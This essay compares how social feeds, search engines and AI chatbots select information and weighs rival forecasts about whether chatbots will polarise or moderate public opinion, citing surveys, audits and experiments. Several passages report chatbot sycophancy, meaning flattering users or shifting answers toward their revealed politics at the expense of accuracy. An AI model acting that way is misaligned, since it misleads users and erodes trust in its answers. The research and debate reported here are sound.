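# What research on feeds and search engines teaches about governing chatbots that select information

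## How feeds, search engines and chatbots choose what people see

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are built on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Many people now ask chatbots about things they would once have typed into a search engine or picked up from a feed, the stream of posts or videos that a platform selects and orders for a user who has typed nothing. All three kinds of system draw on far more material than anyone could read and leave most of it out. Researchers have spent about two decades studying how feeds and search engines do this. How much of their work applies to chatbots depends a good deal on how the three kinds of system work.

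Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, and one resident comes across the subject in all three places.

### In a feed

A feed uses a recommender system, software that predicts which items a user will respond to and selects or orders items accordingly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that these systems largely determine who hears what people say online.

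Meta has published a fairly detailed outline of the system that runs Facebook's feed. The resident opens the app without asking for anything. The software first gathers recent posts from the resident's friends, the Pages they follow and the Groups they have joined, leaving out anything that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. Suppose this turns up a neighbour's furious post about radioactive waste, the local paper's link to a cost study, and forty holiday pictures. The software then draws on thousands of signals about the posts and the resident, such as how often they interact with this neighbour's posts and how long they usually spend on videos. More than 100 models use these signals to predict things like whether the resident will click on a post, comment on it or share it. The system combines the predictions into one relevance score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Near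 the end, it adds posts from accounts that the resident does not follow, and then the ads.

For posts from accounts the resident doesn't follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the most important predictions, including how long the resident will look at a post and whether they will take a screenshot of it. X describes the same pattern for its main feed. It draws one pool of posts from followed accounts and another from everywhere else, uses a model to estimate the probability of each kind of response, and combines the estimates into a weighted score. X has published the code but, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, not the weights, so outsiders know what goes into the score but not how much each part counts.

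Measured behaviour of this kind (clicks, replies, watch time, return visits) is called engagement. Companies tune feeds to increase it because it stands for the attention they sell to advertisers, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

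Several parties shaped what the resident saw. The neighbour and the newspaper wrote the posts. The resident contributed mostly through past choices, such as whom they befriended and what they clicked last month. The software set the order, but Meta decided what it should predict and how much weight each prediction should get. Those decisions can put the furious post above or below the cost study. The resident can overrule some of this by pressing "Show less" or opening a separate tab that lists the newest posts first.

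### In a search engine

A search engine shows the resident results only after they type a query, but it does most of its work before then. Programs called crawlers have copied billions of web pages, which the company stores in an index. When the resident types "nuclear plant town pros and cons", the engine finds pages that match the query in wording or meaning and ranks them. Google's founding idea, PageRank, treated each link from one page to another as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had received many themselves. Current ranking also uses many other signals, including how recent a page is and where the searcher is. Testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that these signals include records of what earlier searchers clicked, so search, like feeds, also relies on behavioural data.

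The resident gets a page of links with a line or two from each. They choose the search words and which links to open, so they have more choice than the Facebook user did. Searching for "nuclear plant cancer risk" brings up different pages from "nuclear plant jobs". The ranking software sets the order of the links, which matters because people click mostly near the top, and Google decides what the software should treat as relevant and trustworthy.

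Personalisation means using data about a person to change what that person gets. It shapes an entire feed but plays a much smaller part in search, where two neighbours who type the same words will see mostly the same list.

Since 2024, Google has often placed an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI, above the list of links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google showed a summary for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries tested in March and April 2026. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, and it was markedly lower for politically sensitive topics. A resident who types "should our town build a nuclear plant?" is therefore far more likely to see a summary than one who types three keywords, unless Google's systems treat the topic as politically sensitive. Google also turns the summaries off for some news queries, especially on breaking stories, according to the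 Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Users may never know that Google made this choice. Google has since joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, its conversational version of search, so a single product now works as both a search engine and a chatbot.

### In a chatbot

With a chatbot, much of the selecting happens months before the resident asks anything.

A chatbot's selection of information begins with pre-training. The company assembles an enormous body of text and adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. The text includes what people have written about reactor accidents, late and over-budget construction, and carbon emissions, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote about each and how much of it the company kept. The company chooses the text, but nobody reviews each argument in it.

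After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. So the company next has people compare draft answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict those judgments, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that explain both sides of a dispute over a nuclear plant to answers that just say "build it", the chatbot will explain both sides more often, including on subjects that no rater ever saw. At this stage, the raters choose which kinds of answers to favor, following guidelines that the company wrote, and AI models now do part of the grading too.

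The company also places a system prompt before every conversation. This is a set of instructions that the user normally does not see, and it might tell the model to stay neutral on political disputes. Training takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, but a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and change everyone's answers that evening.

Many chatbots also store notes from earlier conversations with the user, or the conversations themselves. The resident may once have mentioned being an out-of-work electrician or having a child with asthma. The software can include that fact with the question it sends to the model, and the answer may then open with construction jobs or emergency planning. This is how chatbots personalise answers, and the resident may not remember having supplied the information.

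A chatbot with web access may search the web before it replies. The model writes its own search queries, receives pages, and composes a search-grounded answer from them, usually with citations. Its sources can differ widely from those of an ordinary Google search. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries through five systems and found an overlap of only 24–25% between the 100 web domains most used by GPT with search and those most used by ordinary Google Search. The user sees the sources that the answer cites, but not the pages that the model passed over.

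In the last step, the model writes the answer, perhaps three hundred words on cost, jobs, waste and safety. This determines which consideration comes first and how many sentences each one gets. The choice of words is partly random, so asking the same question twice produces two different texts, even without personalisation. The resident can also argue with the answer, which a list of links doesn't allow. According to the Reuters Institute, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they ask follow-up questions, the most common activity among these users.

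### Where the three systems part

A Facebook user makes no request, so the software has only past behaviour to work from and selects posts by predicted engagement. Because chatbot users say what they want, designers can aim for good answers instead, though the company may well still want users to return.

Feeds and search results pages show users many items. The ninth link may get few clicks, but a user who distrusts the first eight can still scroll to it. A chatbot usually gives one reply. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that such a reply looks like an objective summary but hides choices about what to present and which perspectives to stress. If the model leaves out an argument, the text shows no visible gap, so users have to suspect that there is another side before they can ask for it.

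Chatbots also change who writes what people see. A neighbour wrote the furious post and a consultancy wrote the cost study; Facebook and Google only decided how prominently to show them. When a chatbot answers that plants of this size tend to run over budget, it has written that sentence itself, even if a citation follows, and the sentence can be wrong even when the cited page is right.

A chatbot's answer is hard for anyone but the user to find, because it exists in one conversation. Asking again produces a different text, perhaps from a model the company has since updated, and without the user's stored memory. By contrast, a journalist can type the same words into a search engine and get something close to what other people in a town see. The exact order of one resident's feed is private, but the public posts in it have addresses where others can read them.

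### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets out what online services must do about illegal content and, for the largest of them, about wider harms to society. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and it entered into force in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its drafters had in mind companies that spread or point to other people's content at a large scale, such as search engines, online marketplaces, and social networks whose feeds had carried disinformation and illegal posts. The law therefore treats an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and passes it on to the public, and a search engine as one that takes a query and returns results from across the web. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and very large online search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which have at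 least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections and the welfare of minors, and give approved researchers access to some of their data. A chatbot that writes its own text fits neither category neatly, though one that also searches the web partly fits the search engine category.

### How many people get information this way

By the companies' own counts, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a December 2026 Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave a similar figure for AI Mode in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. AI Overviews reach more people than any of these, over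 2.5 billion a month, according to a Google figure repeated in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. But these totals include people who wanted a recipe or a piece of code, and a person counts as an AI Overviews user whenever an overview appears above their search results.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. Four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. Six in ten say they read AI summaries in search results, and another tenth are not sure whether they have.

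News is the smaller part of chatbot use everywhere. Across the countries that the Reuters Institute surveys, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and only 1% of people call them their main source. Weekly use for news is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. The growth has come largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that the figure is not rising in the UK and the US. By comparison, 54% of people in the institute's 48 markets get news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

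Three other surveys asked about chatbots and the older systems in a single question. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* covered one of them, a Pew poll on breaking news. For another, caucusai worked with a polling firm to ask 1,892 registered US voters how they would learn about candidates (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). For the oldest, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues questioned 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

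| What people said | Chatbots | Search engines | Social media | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they look first for breaking news (US, 2025) | 1% | 28% | 19% | Mediaite |
| Likely to use to learn about candidates (US, May 2026) | 15% | 62% | 53% | caucusai |
| Used for political information before the election (UK, 2024) | 9% | 29% | 36% | Luettgau and colleagues |

The UK figure is more than two years old, and it depends on the question's wording. A broader question in the same survey, about researching current affairs and political issues, put chatbot use at up to 13% of eligible voters.

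Few people, then, deliberately go to a chatbot for news or politics. Far more go to a search engine, where the first thing they read may be written by an AI. It is unclear, as caucusai concede, how many of the 62% will get an AI Overview about a candidate. Google shows summaries less often on political topics, which should keep the number down, but it can change that rate at any time.

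## Two opposite forecasts: chatbots repeat the harms of feeds, or undo them

Suppose the resident already dislikes the planned nuclear plant and asks a chatbot about it every few days. Some writers expect the answers to move gradually towards the resident's view, because people return to sources that confirm what they think. Others expect the resident to keep hearing, in a patient tone, roughly what energy economists and radiation scientists would say, and eventually to accept some of it. Most of these writers think that feeds did political damage, but they disagree about the cause, and so about whether chatbots share it.

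### The case that chatbots will go the way of feeds

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, made the pessimistic case in June 2026. Both are professors at Northwestern University who study what divides Americans. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. When a product is free and advertisers pay for it, the company earns its money by capturing users' attention.
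2. Such a company drifts towards whatever keeps people on the product, without anyone deciding to cause harm. Facebook began replacing its newest-first feed with an engagement-based one in 2009, Twitter and YouTube followed, and polarisation was a by-product.
3. Chatbots already show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and what challenges people rarely keeps them coming back.
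4. Chatbot companies are now turning to advertising.
5. So chatbots will come to validate their users' political grievances, leaving people surer of their own views and more contemptuous of the other side.

Good evidence supports the second step for feeds. Brady and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outraged posts won likes and shares became more likely to post outrage again. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed hostile posts about political opponents more prominently than a newest-first feed did, and that users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who is hopeful about chatbots, cites both studies in an essay that Asia Times republished, so the two camps share much of this evidence.

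But a chatbot can't repeat that process exactly. Twitter promoted furious posts that people had written in public, partly to win approval, and someone talking to a chatbot has no audience. Brady and Finkel's argument therefore depends on a different mechanism, private flattery. The research on feeds supports their general point that a company chasing attention can do harm it never intended, but it doesn't establish that flattery divides people the way public outrage did.

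They also name broadcast television as an earlier business that depended on capturing attention, which is an awkward example for them. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews treats American network television as perhaps the best example of a medium that gave people a shared sense of reality. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. All three networks sold advertising, but with so few competitors, none gained much by standing out. So advertising alone doesn't push a medium towards division; the number of rivals and what holds an audience also matter. Chatbots have a handful of big suppliers, but users can switch in seconds, so it isn't obvious whether their market is more like that of network television or feeds.

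Brady and Finkel answer two objections. The first is that experiments have shown chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Brady and Finkel reply that the researchers had set up those chatbots to challenge users with evidence, which a company hoping for long sessions has little reason to do. The second is that OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel think this promise doesn't address the danger, since a company that depends on engagement can tune the whole product to increase it even if advertisers never influence an answer.

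Other writers who argue from the history of social media do worry that advertisers will influence chatbots' answers. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024) predicted, nearly two years before ads reached ChatGPT, that AI companies would come under pressure to put ads into conversations. People have learned to scroll past the ads on a search results page, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, trace the pattern back to 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public as a free service that made its money from attention and personal data. They think AI companies have every incentive to do the same but don't consider it inevitable, and they point to public alternatives such as Switzerland's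 Apertus model.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, is more precise about how the promises might fail. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig recalls that Facebook once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig expects OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's rules but fears that later ones won't. Because this forecast is about gradual change, an audit that found no problems with ChatGPT today would not refute it.

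Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argues that social media mattered chiefly because it removed the gatekeepers, the editors and broadcasters who had decided which views reached a large audience. On this account, beliefs that were already popular became visible and then normal, and engagement algorithms were never the main problem. If that is right, Brady and Finkel have blamed the wrong feature of social media. A chatbot could be designed to maximise engagement and still lack what made feeds disruptive, because its users can't post in it for others to read.

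### The case that chatbots will undo the damage

Dan Williams, the philosopher who wrote that essay, turned to chatbots in another, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, in March 2026. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes it at length, and the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised it in several articles. The argument runs:

1. Social media shifted influence from experts and established gatekeepers to the general public, and its algorithms often amplified alarming and divisive messages.
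2. Chatbot companies profit by offering expert-level intelligence to everyone. Partisan or false answers make the product worse and expose the company to lawsuits and bad publicity.
3. Chatbots therefore give answers that lean heavily towards expert opinion.
4. They are also better at getting it across than human experts. They can address a doubter's particular reasons for doubt, they don't tire, and they don't condescend.
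5. So as people turn to chatbots, public opinion will move back towards the experts.

Williams calls this "technocratising" and claims only an effect "at the margin". Most people pay little attention to politics, and Williams thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media. Williams also calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, as Hvylya reports, says the strongest reason for believing it is extensive personal use of chatbots.

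Matthews adds a reason to expect convergence. Unlike a feed, a chatbot behaves basically the same for everyone until someone gives it context. Matthews's example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether Good had tried to run the agent over. Grok said no, which annoyed many of the conservatives who had asked. Matthews reports that the main rival chatbots gave similar answers.

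The agreement looks weaker on a larger sample. Smith cites a study by Renault and colleagues of 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, to check claims on X. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other false. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time, somewhat less than the 64% of the time that the humans agreed with one another.

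Smith makes the same forecast for a different reason. A chatbot learns from text by people of all parties, so a Democrat who talks to one hears views closer to the national average than to the average among their friends. But average opinion can differ from expert opinion. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, illustrates this with climate change, where news outlets undermined the expert consensus by giving sceptics equal time in the name of balance. Where most of the public disagrees with most specialists, Smith's mechanism would move answers toward the public's view and Williams's toward the specialists', a conflict that the phrase "moderate, expert-aligned" obscures.

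The political commentator Hanania (2026) defends the commercial premise most firmly. Hanania argues that people use these models because they want accurate information and nobody sets out to be brainwashed, so few people would buy a chatbot advertised as telling them what they want to hear. Conservative influencers once promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that turned out to be a rebranded Android phone normally sold for $119, but most people buy whatever works best. This argument is persuasive about openly partisan products but much less so about flattery, because a company can flatter users without advertising it, and a flattered user may sincerely believe that the answer was accurate. Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing, so what paying customers want may not determine how the company treats everyone else.

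Williams's fourth step, about persuasion, depends on people seeing the chatbot as neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this by briefly warning some participants that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact, and those participants pushed back more in conversation. American politicians already complain about "woke AI", so many users will hear such warnings from people they trust.

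### Burn-Murdoch's analysis

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the optimistic forecast in an article published on 28 March 2026 and excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He opens by dividing media much as Matthews does, arguing that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television gave elites and experts a near monopoly.

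In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots on topics from the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of Americans with tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society. According to Hvylya, the test covered 61 topics. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, which were also language models. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch then matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

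Every chatbot tested nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, so most people moved to the right but conservative hardliners moved back towards the middle. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all pulled users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, so most people moved slightly to the left but those on the far left moved back towards the middle. The pattern held on average even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

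The contrast with social media came from the same survey, which Burn-Murdoch had used a year earlier to show that people who post on social media over-represent both the radical right and the radical left. Posters were also more likely than the population as a whole to believe in rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, claims that the chatbots almost never endorsed. But this compares the opinions of people who post with what chatbots write, and doesn't measure how either posts or chatbot answers affect readers.

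James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, attacked the method a week later in UnHerd (2026). By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final position with a weighted average:

final position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Under the formula, on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot that always answers at −1 moves a user at −9 to −7.4, a user at +9 to +7, and a user at 0 to −0.2. The gap between the two partisans shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. Burn-Murdoch reports this pattern for the centre-left chatbots, and the formula will produce it for any chatbot that gives everybody the same moderate answer. The formula can move a user outwards only if the chatbot's position is more extreme than the user's own. It would show no effect for a chatbot that agreed with everyone, even if real people came away more convinced.

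The 20% weight is doubtful as well. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of how well chatbots persuade people, but Rosen-Birch points out that the researchers had told those chatbots to persuade. An ordinary chatbot answering a question has no such instruction. Burn-Murdoch measured the positions chatbots take and how far they follow a user towards the extremes, but only assumed how much they move people's opinions.

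People's positions on the political spectrum also depend on how they are measured. In the From Arse to Elbow post, the blogger objects that Burn-Murdoch's charts put most Americans left of centre, with the largest group at the far left end. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data exaggerated the differences between the parties and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the people whom chatbots are said to draw away from extremism are ordinary Democrats.

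A later Washington Post test found a different pattern. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Grok leaned left more often than right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Burn-Murdoch had found Gemini leaning about as far left as GPT. The two results can both be correct, because the Post looked at which arguments the chatbots offered and the models may have changed between the tests. But neither result reliably predicts what the same chatbots will say next year.

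Two experiments had people talk to chatbots, and their results point in different directions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some then talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations narrowed the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrowing to the fact that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't considered. When they instructed it to flatter more, the narrowing shrank, but the gap still didn't widen.

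*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared chatbots' effect on political opinions with that of deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of citizens study an issue and discuss it together. About 44% of participants said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views, and on average the changes resembled those in the polls. But the spread of opinion, measured by its standard deviation, rose by 0.11 on US political questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original poll. So people can shift in the expert-approved direction on average while ending up further apart. Politics may also work differently from investing. This second experiment is closer to the subject of Burn-Murdoch's thesis than the first, and its results are less encouraging.

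*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links ChatGPT to political positions that are further apart and to less hostility between the sides. This result matches neither forecast, since Brady and Finkel predict that both disagreement and hostility will get worse, and the optimists mostly expect both to improve.

Burn-Murdoch's test also leaves out long personal histories, since a simulated user with a persona hasn't spent a year telling the chatbot about work, family and politics. Matthews, who shares the optimism, names sycophancy as the biggest reason for doubt. Matthews suspects that it affects a minority of users after a lot of context has built up, but admits not knowing how common it is. Lawsuits may push companies to train it away. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that answers shifted towards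 the politics that users revealed over several turns.

### When the consensus is wrong

Even if the optimists are right that millions of people will move towards the same expert-approved positions, that could still be bad for those people. Matthews's own favourite example illustrates the problem. In 1961, the head of the television network CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. The networks had given Americans a shared picture of the world, and for a while it left out the case for civil disobedience in the South.

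Williams accepts the general point. A century ago, the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed "intelligence bureaus" that would assemble the facts for citizens who could not gather them on their own. Hvylya reports that Williams thinks commercial chatbots are a version of these bureaus and share their weakness of relying on experts who are often biased and wrong. Chatbots might also reduce the variety of views in society, making it less likely that somebody notices errors. The From Arse to Elbow post makes this criticism from the left, arguing that the political centre had no good explanation of the 2008 financial crash and that some of today's fringe opinions will turn out to be correct.

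Getting a second opinion from another chatbot may not help much. Smith cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that different companies' models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Smith still welcomes a push towards consensus, arguing that social media has gone too far the other way, but acknowledges that people can agree and still be wrong. Roper finds Williams's argument attractive but complains that media owners have given way to AI companies with no interest in holding the powerful to account.

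Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, review research on what happens when many people get answers from the same confident-sounding source. They argue that chatbot outputs drift towards the average and lose cultural and moral variety, and that people's own work and opinions then become more alike. Answers can still differ between languages, which someone who reads only one language has no way to notice. In a study they cite, Google's Bard (now Gemini) declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

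The same review also claims that chatbots reinforce what each user already believes. This and the complaint about uniformity can both be partly true, since a chatbot might flatter two opponents with the same stock phrases. But the more a chatbot adapts the substance of its answers to each user, the less it can press one view on everyone. Uniformity is therefore a serious worry mainly if Brady and Finkel are wrong about where chatbots are heading.

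### What would decide between them

The two forecasts rest on different answers to three factual questions.

The two forecasts depend on what companies optimise chatbots for. Brady and Finkel's assumes that attention will matter more to companies as advertising grows, while Williams's assumes that accuracy will remain what sells chatbots. Both assumptions could be true of the same company if it serves businesses that pay for correct work and a much larger public that pays nothing.

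If a supporter and an opponent of the nuclear plant ask a chatbot the same question and receive different facts, chatbots won't bring the town together, however accurate they are on average. If both receive the same facts, flattery is less able to divide them, but it matters much more whether those facts are right.

Both forecasts depend on how much chatbots' answers affect people's beliefs. Pessimists assume that agreement hardens opinions, while optimists assume that patient explanation changes them. If a typical answer has little effect, both sides have overestimated it, whichever is right about its direction.

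## The argument that a single answer makes the chatbot a gatekeeper

Dan Williams thinks social media mattered chiefly because it removed the gatekeepers, and chatbots may bring them back. The classic gatekeeper is a newspaper editor who receives hundreds of agency stories a day and prints a few dozen. (The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses the word, as a legal category for dominant platforms.) A third view of chatbots, which comes mostly from researchers who study search, focuses on the move from a list of results to one composed answer. This complaint would still apply if a company stopped chasing engagement and gave every user identical replies.

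### From ranked lists to direct answers

The complaint began with search engines. Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines raised political as well as technical questions, because they systematically gave some sites prominence and excluded others, partly by design and partly by accident. They thought this conflicted with the values that had won the web its support, and they doubted that the market would correct it.

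*Does Google shape what we know?* presents the opposing argument that Google only channels people's attention, while other media supply the content. This is a reasonable defence of a list of links, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot, which also writes the content.

In the seminar report *Conversational Search* (2020), Martin Potthast, a computer scientist at Leipzig, defined a direct answer as a single reply that settles a possibly complex question without further exchange with the person asking. Search engines already displayed facts and definitions in boxes above the links, and voice assistants usually gave no hint that other answers existed. Direct answers save time, but they may be wrong, and they leave people fewer possibilities to weigh when they make a decision. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021) accept that users seem to prefer direct answers but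 argue that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear. In later slides, Potthast (2023) traced search from the card catalogue to the language model and asked whether people or machines organise the knowledge at each stage. With a direct answer, the machine both finds the sources and compares them, whereas users given a list do the comparing themselves.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, made the fullest case for letting users compare sources themselves. Shah (2024) recalls in *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?* that they began writing in the summer of 2021 in response to Google's promotion of LaMDA, an early conversational model. One of their examples is a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web holds pages from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A tenant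 who scans a list of these pages learns what kinds of help exist, including some they hadn't thought to ask for. If a model blends the pages into a paragraph with a link or two, the tenant gets some help but doesn't see the alternatives.

Another example is someone in the US who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse but doesn't know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A list shows each organisation's name beside its number, so the searcher has a chance to notice this.

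Shah and Bender strongly doubted what language models could do, and that part of their paper is now outdated. A current chatbot may well list several tenants' organisations, warn about the predatory ones, or ask which insurer the user has. But the user still depends on the model to raise the distinction that matters, whereas a list sometimes lets people notice one that nobody planned for. Shah and Bender also criticise ordinary search for placing misinformation beside credible sources, and they accept that a direct answer can serve someone who knows exactly what they are looking for.

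Ghosh and colleagues go further and ask whether AI needed to take the form of a chatbot at all. Their counterexamples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures without holding a conversation. They also point out that older tools exposed the intermediate steps. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions as formulas, and a search engine returns sources that people have to interpret. A chatbot presents finished prose instead of showing those steps. It often ends by suggesting what to do next, which makes users feel in control, but it rarely indicates that the answer itself is open to dispute.

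### Five decisions inside one answer

"Gatekeeping" covers several decisions here, and chatbots are not equally new in all of them.

Selecting sources is the most familiar form of gatekeeping. Thousands of pages about nuclear plants exist, so someone or something has to pick a handful, and search engines have always done so.

Leaving out a view is a newer concern than ranking it low. A search engine can list the case against the plant as the fortieth result, but a chatbot can omit it with no sign that anything is missing.

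A chatbot also chooses the wording. "Critics worry about cost" and "most recent plants have run far over budget" could summarise the same page, but they would give a resident quite different impressions. Wording can also imply that the assumption behind a question is true. In 2021 Google responded to "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a highlighted snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argue that a good system would have challenged the question.

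*Answer Bubbles* also examined how confident answers sound, counting tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in answers to 11,000 queries. They made up 2.5% of the words that GPT-4o-mini wrote without web access, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%, so the answers became flatter rather than more emphatic. Some of the drop in tentative words is appropriate, since a model that has just looked up a date has less need of "perhaps". A word count can't separate those cases from the ones where the summary left out doubts expressed in the source. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model by now.

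Finally, a chatbot can decline to answer. Google showed an AI Overview for only 57.8% of the same 11,000 queries, but people still had the links when it didn't. Someone whose chatbot refuses gets nothing and has to go elsewhere, like the users who asked Google's Bard about Vladimir Putin in Russian. But users can see a refusal, so it is easier to complain about than an omission.

### A worked example with ten links

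Granka (2010) looked back at the early worries about search engines and argued that online diversity should be measured in a new way because the technology had changed. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what such a measure might look like for chatbots.

Suppose residents search for "would a nuclear plant lower our electricity bills?" and get ten links, seven to pages that conclude it would and three to pages that conclude it wouldn't. Each resident opens exactly one link, and the links, from first to tenth, get 28, 15, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5% of the clicks. If the three dissenting pages rank third, sixth and ninth, 23% of the residents (11 + 7 + 5) open one of them.

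| What residents get | Share who meet the minority view |
|---|---|
| Ten links, minority pages at ranks 1, 2 and 3 | 54% |
| Ten links, minority pages at ranks 3, 6 and 9 | 23% |
| Ten links, minority pages at ranks 8, 9 and 10 | 16% |
| One answer that reports both views | 100% |
| One answer that omits the minority view | 0% |

Even when the list puts the dissenting pages in its top three places, nearly half of residents miss them, while an answer that reports both views reaches everyone who reads it. The list does better if each resident opens two different links, choosing in the same proportions: the 23% then rises to about 44%. Some people will also learn of the minority view from the titles and snippets without clicking.

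A chatbot doesn't always give the same reply. If it includes the minority view in a fraction *q* of its answers, the share of residents who see the view is also *q*, and the chatbot informs more people than the middle list whenever *q* is above 0.23. It could leave the view out of half its answers and still inform more than twice as many people as the middle list, so a single answer doesn't have to narrow what a town knows.

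More depends on one decision when a chatbot gives a single answer. Under the middle list, 2,300 people in a town of 10,000 open a dissenting page, and some of them will mention it to a neighbour or raise it at the council meeting. If a training choice or a line in the system prompt leads the chatbot to leave the view out every time, nobody learns of it from the chatbot and can pass it on.

The table also counts every encounter with a dissenting view equally. A resident who opens a dissenting page reads the whole case in its author's words, while the reader of a balanced answer may get only a one-sentence summary, with whatever doubt the model added.

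### Follow-up questions, citations and rival chatbots

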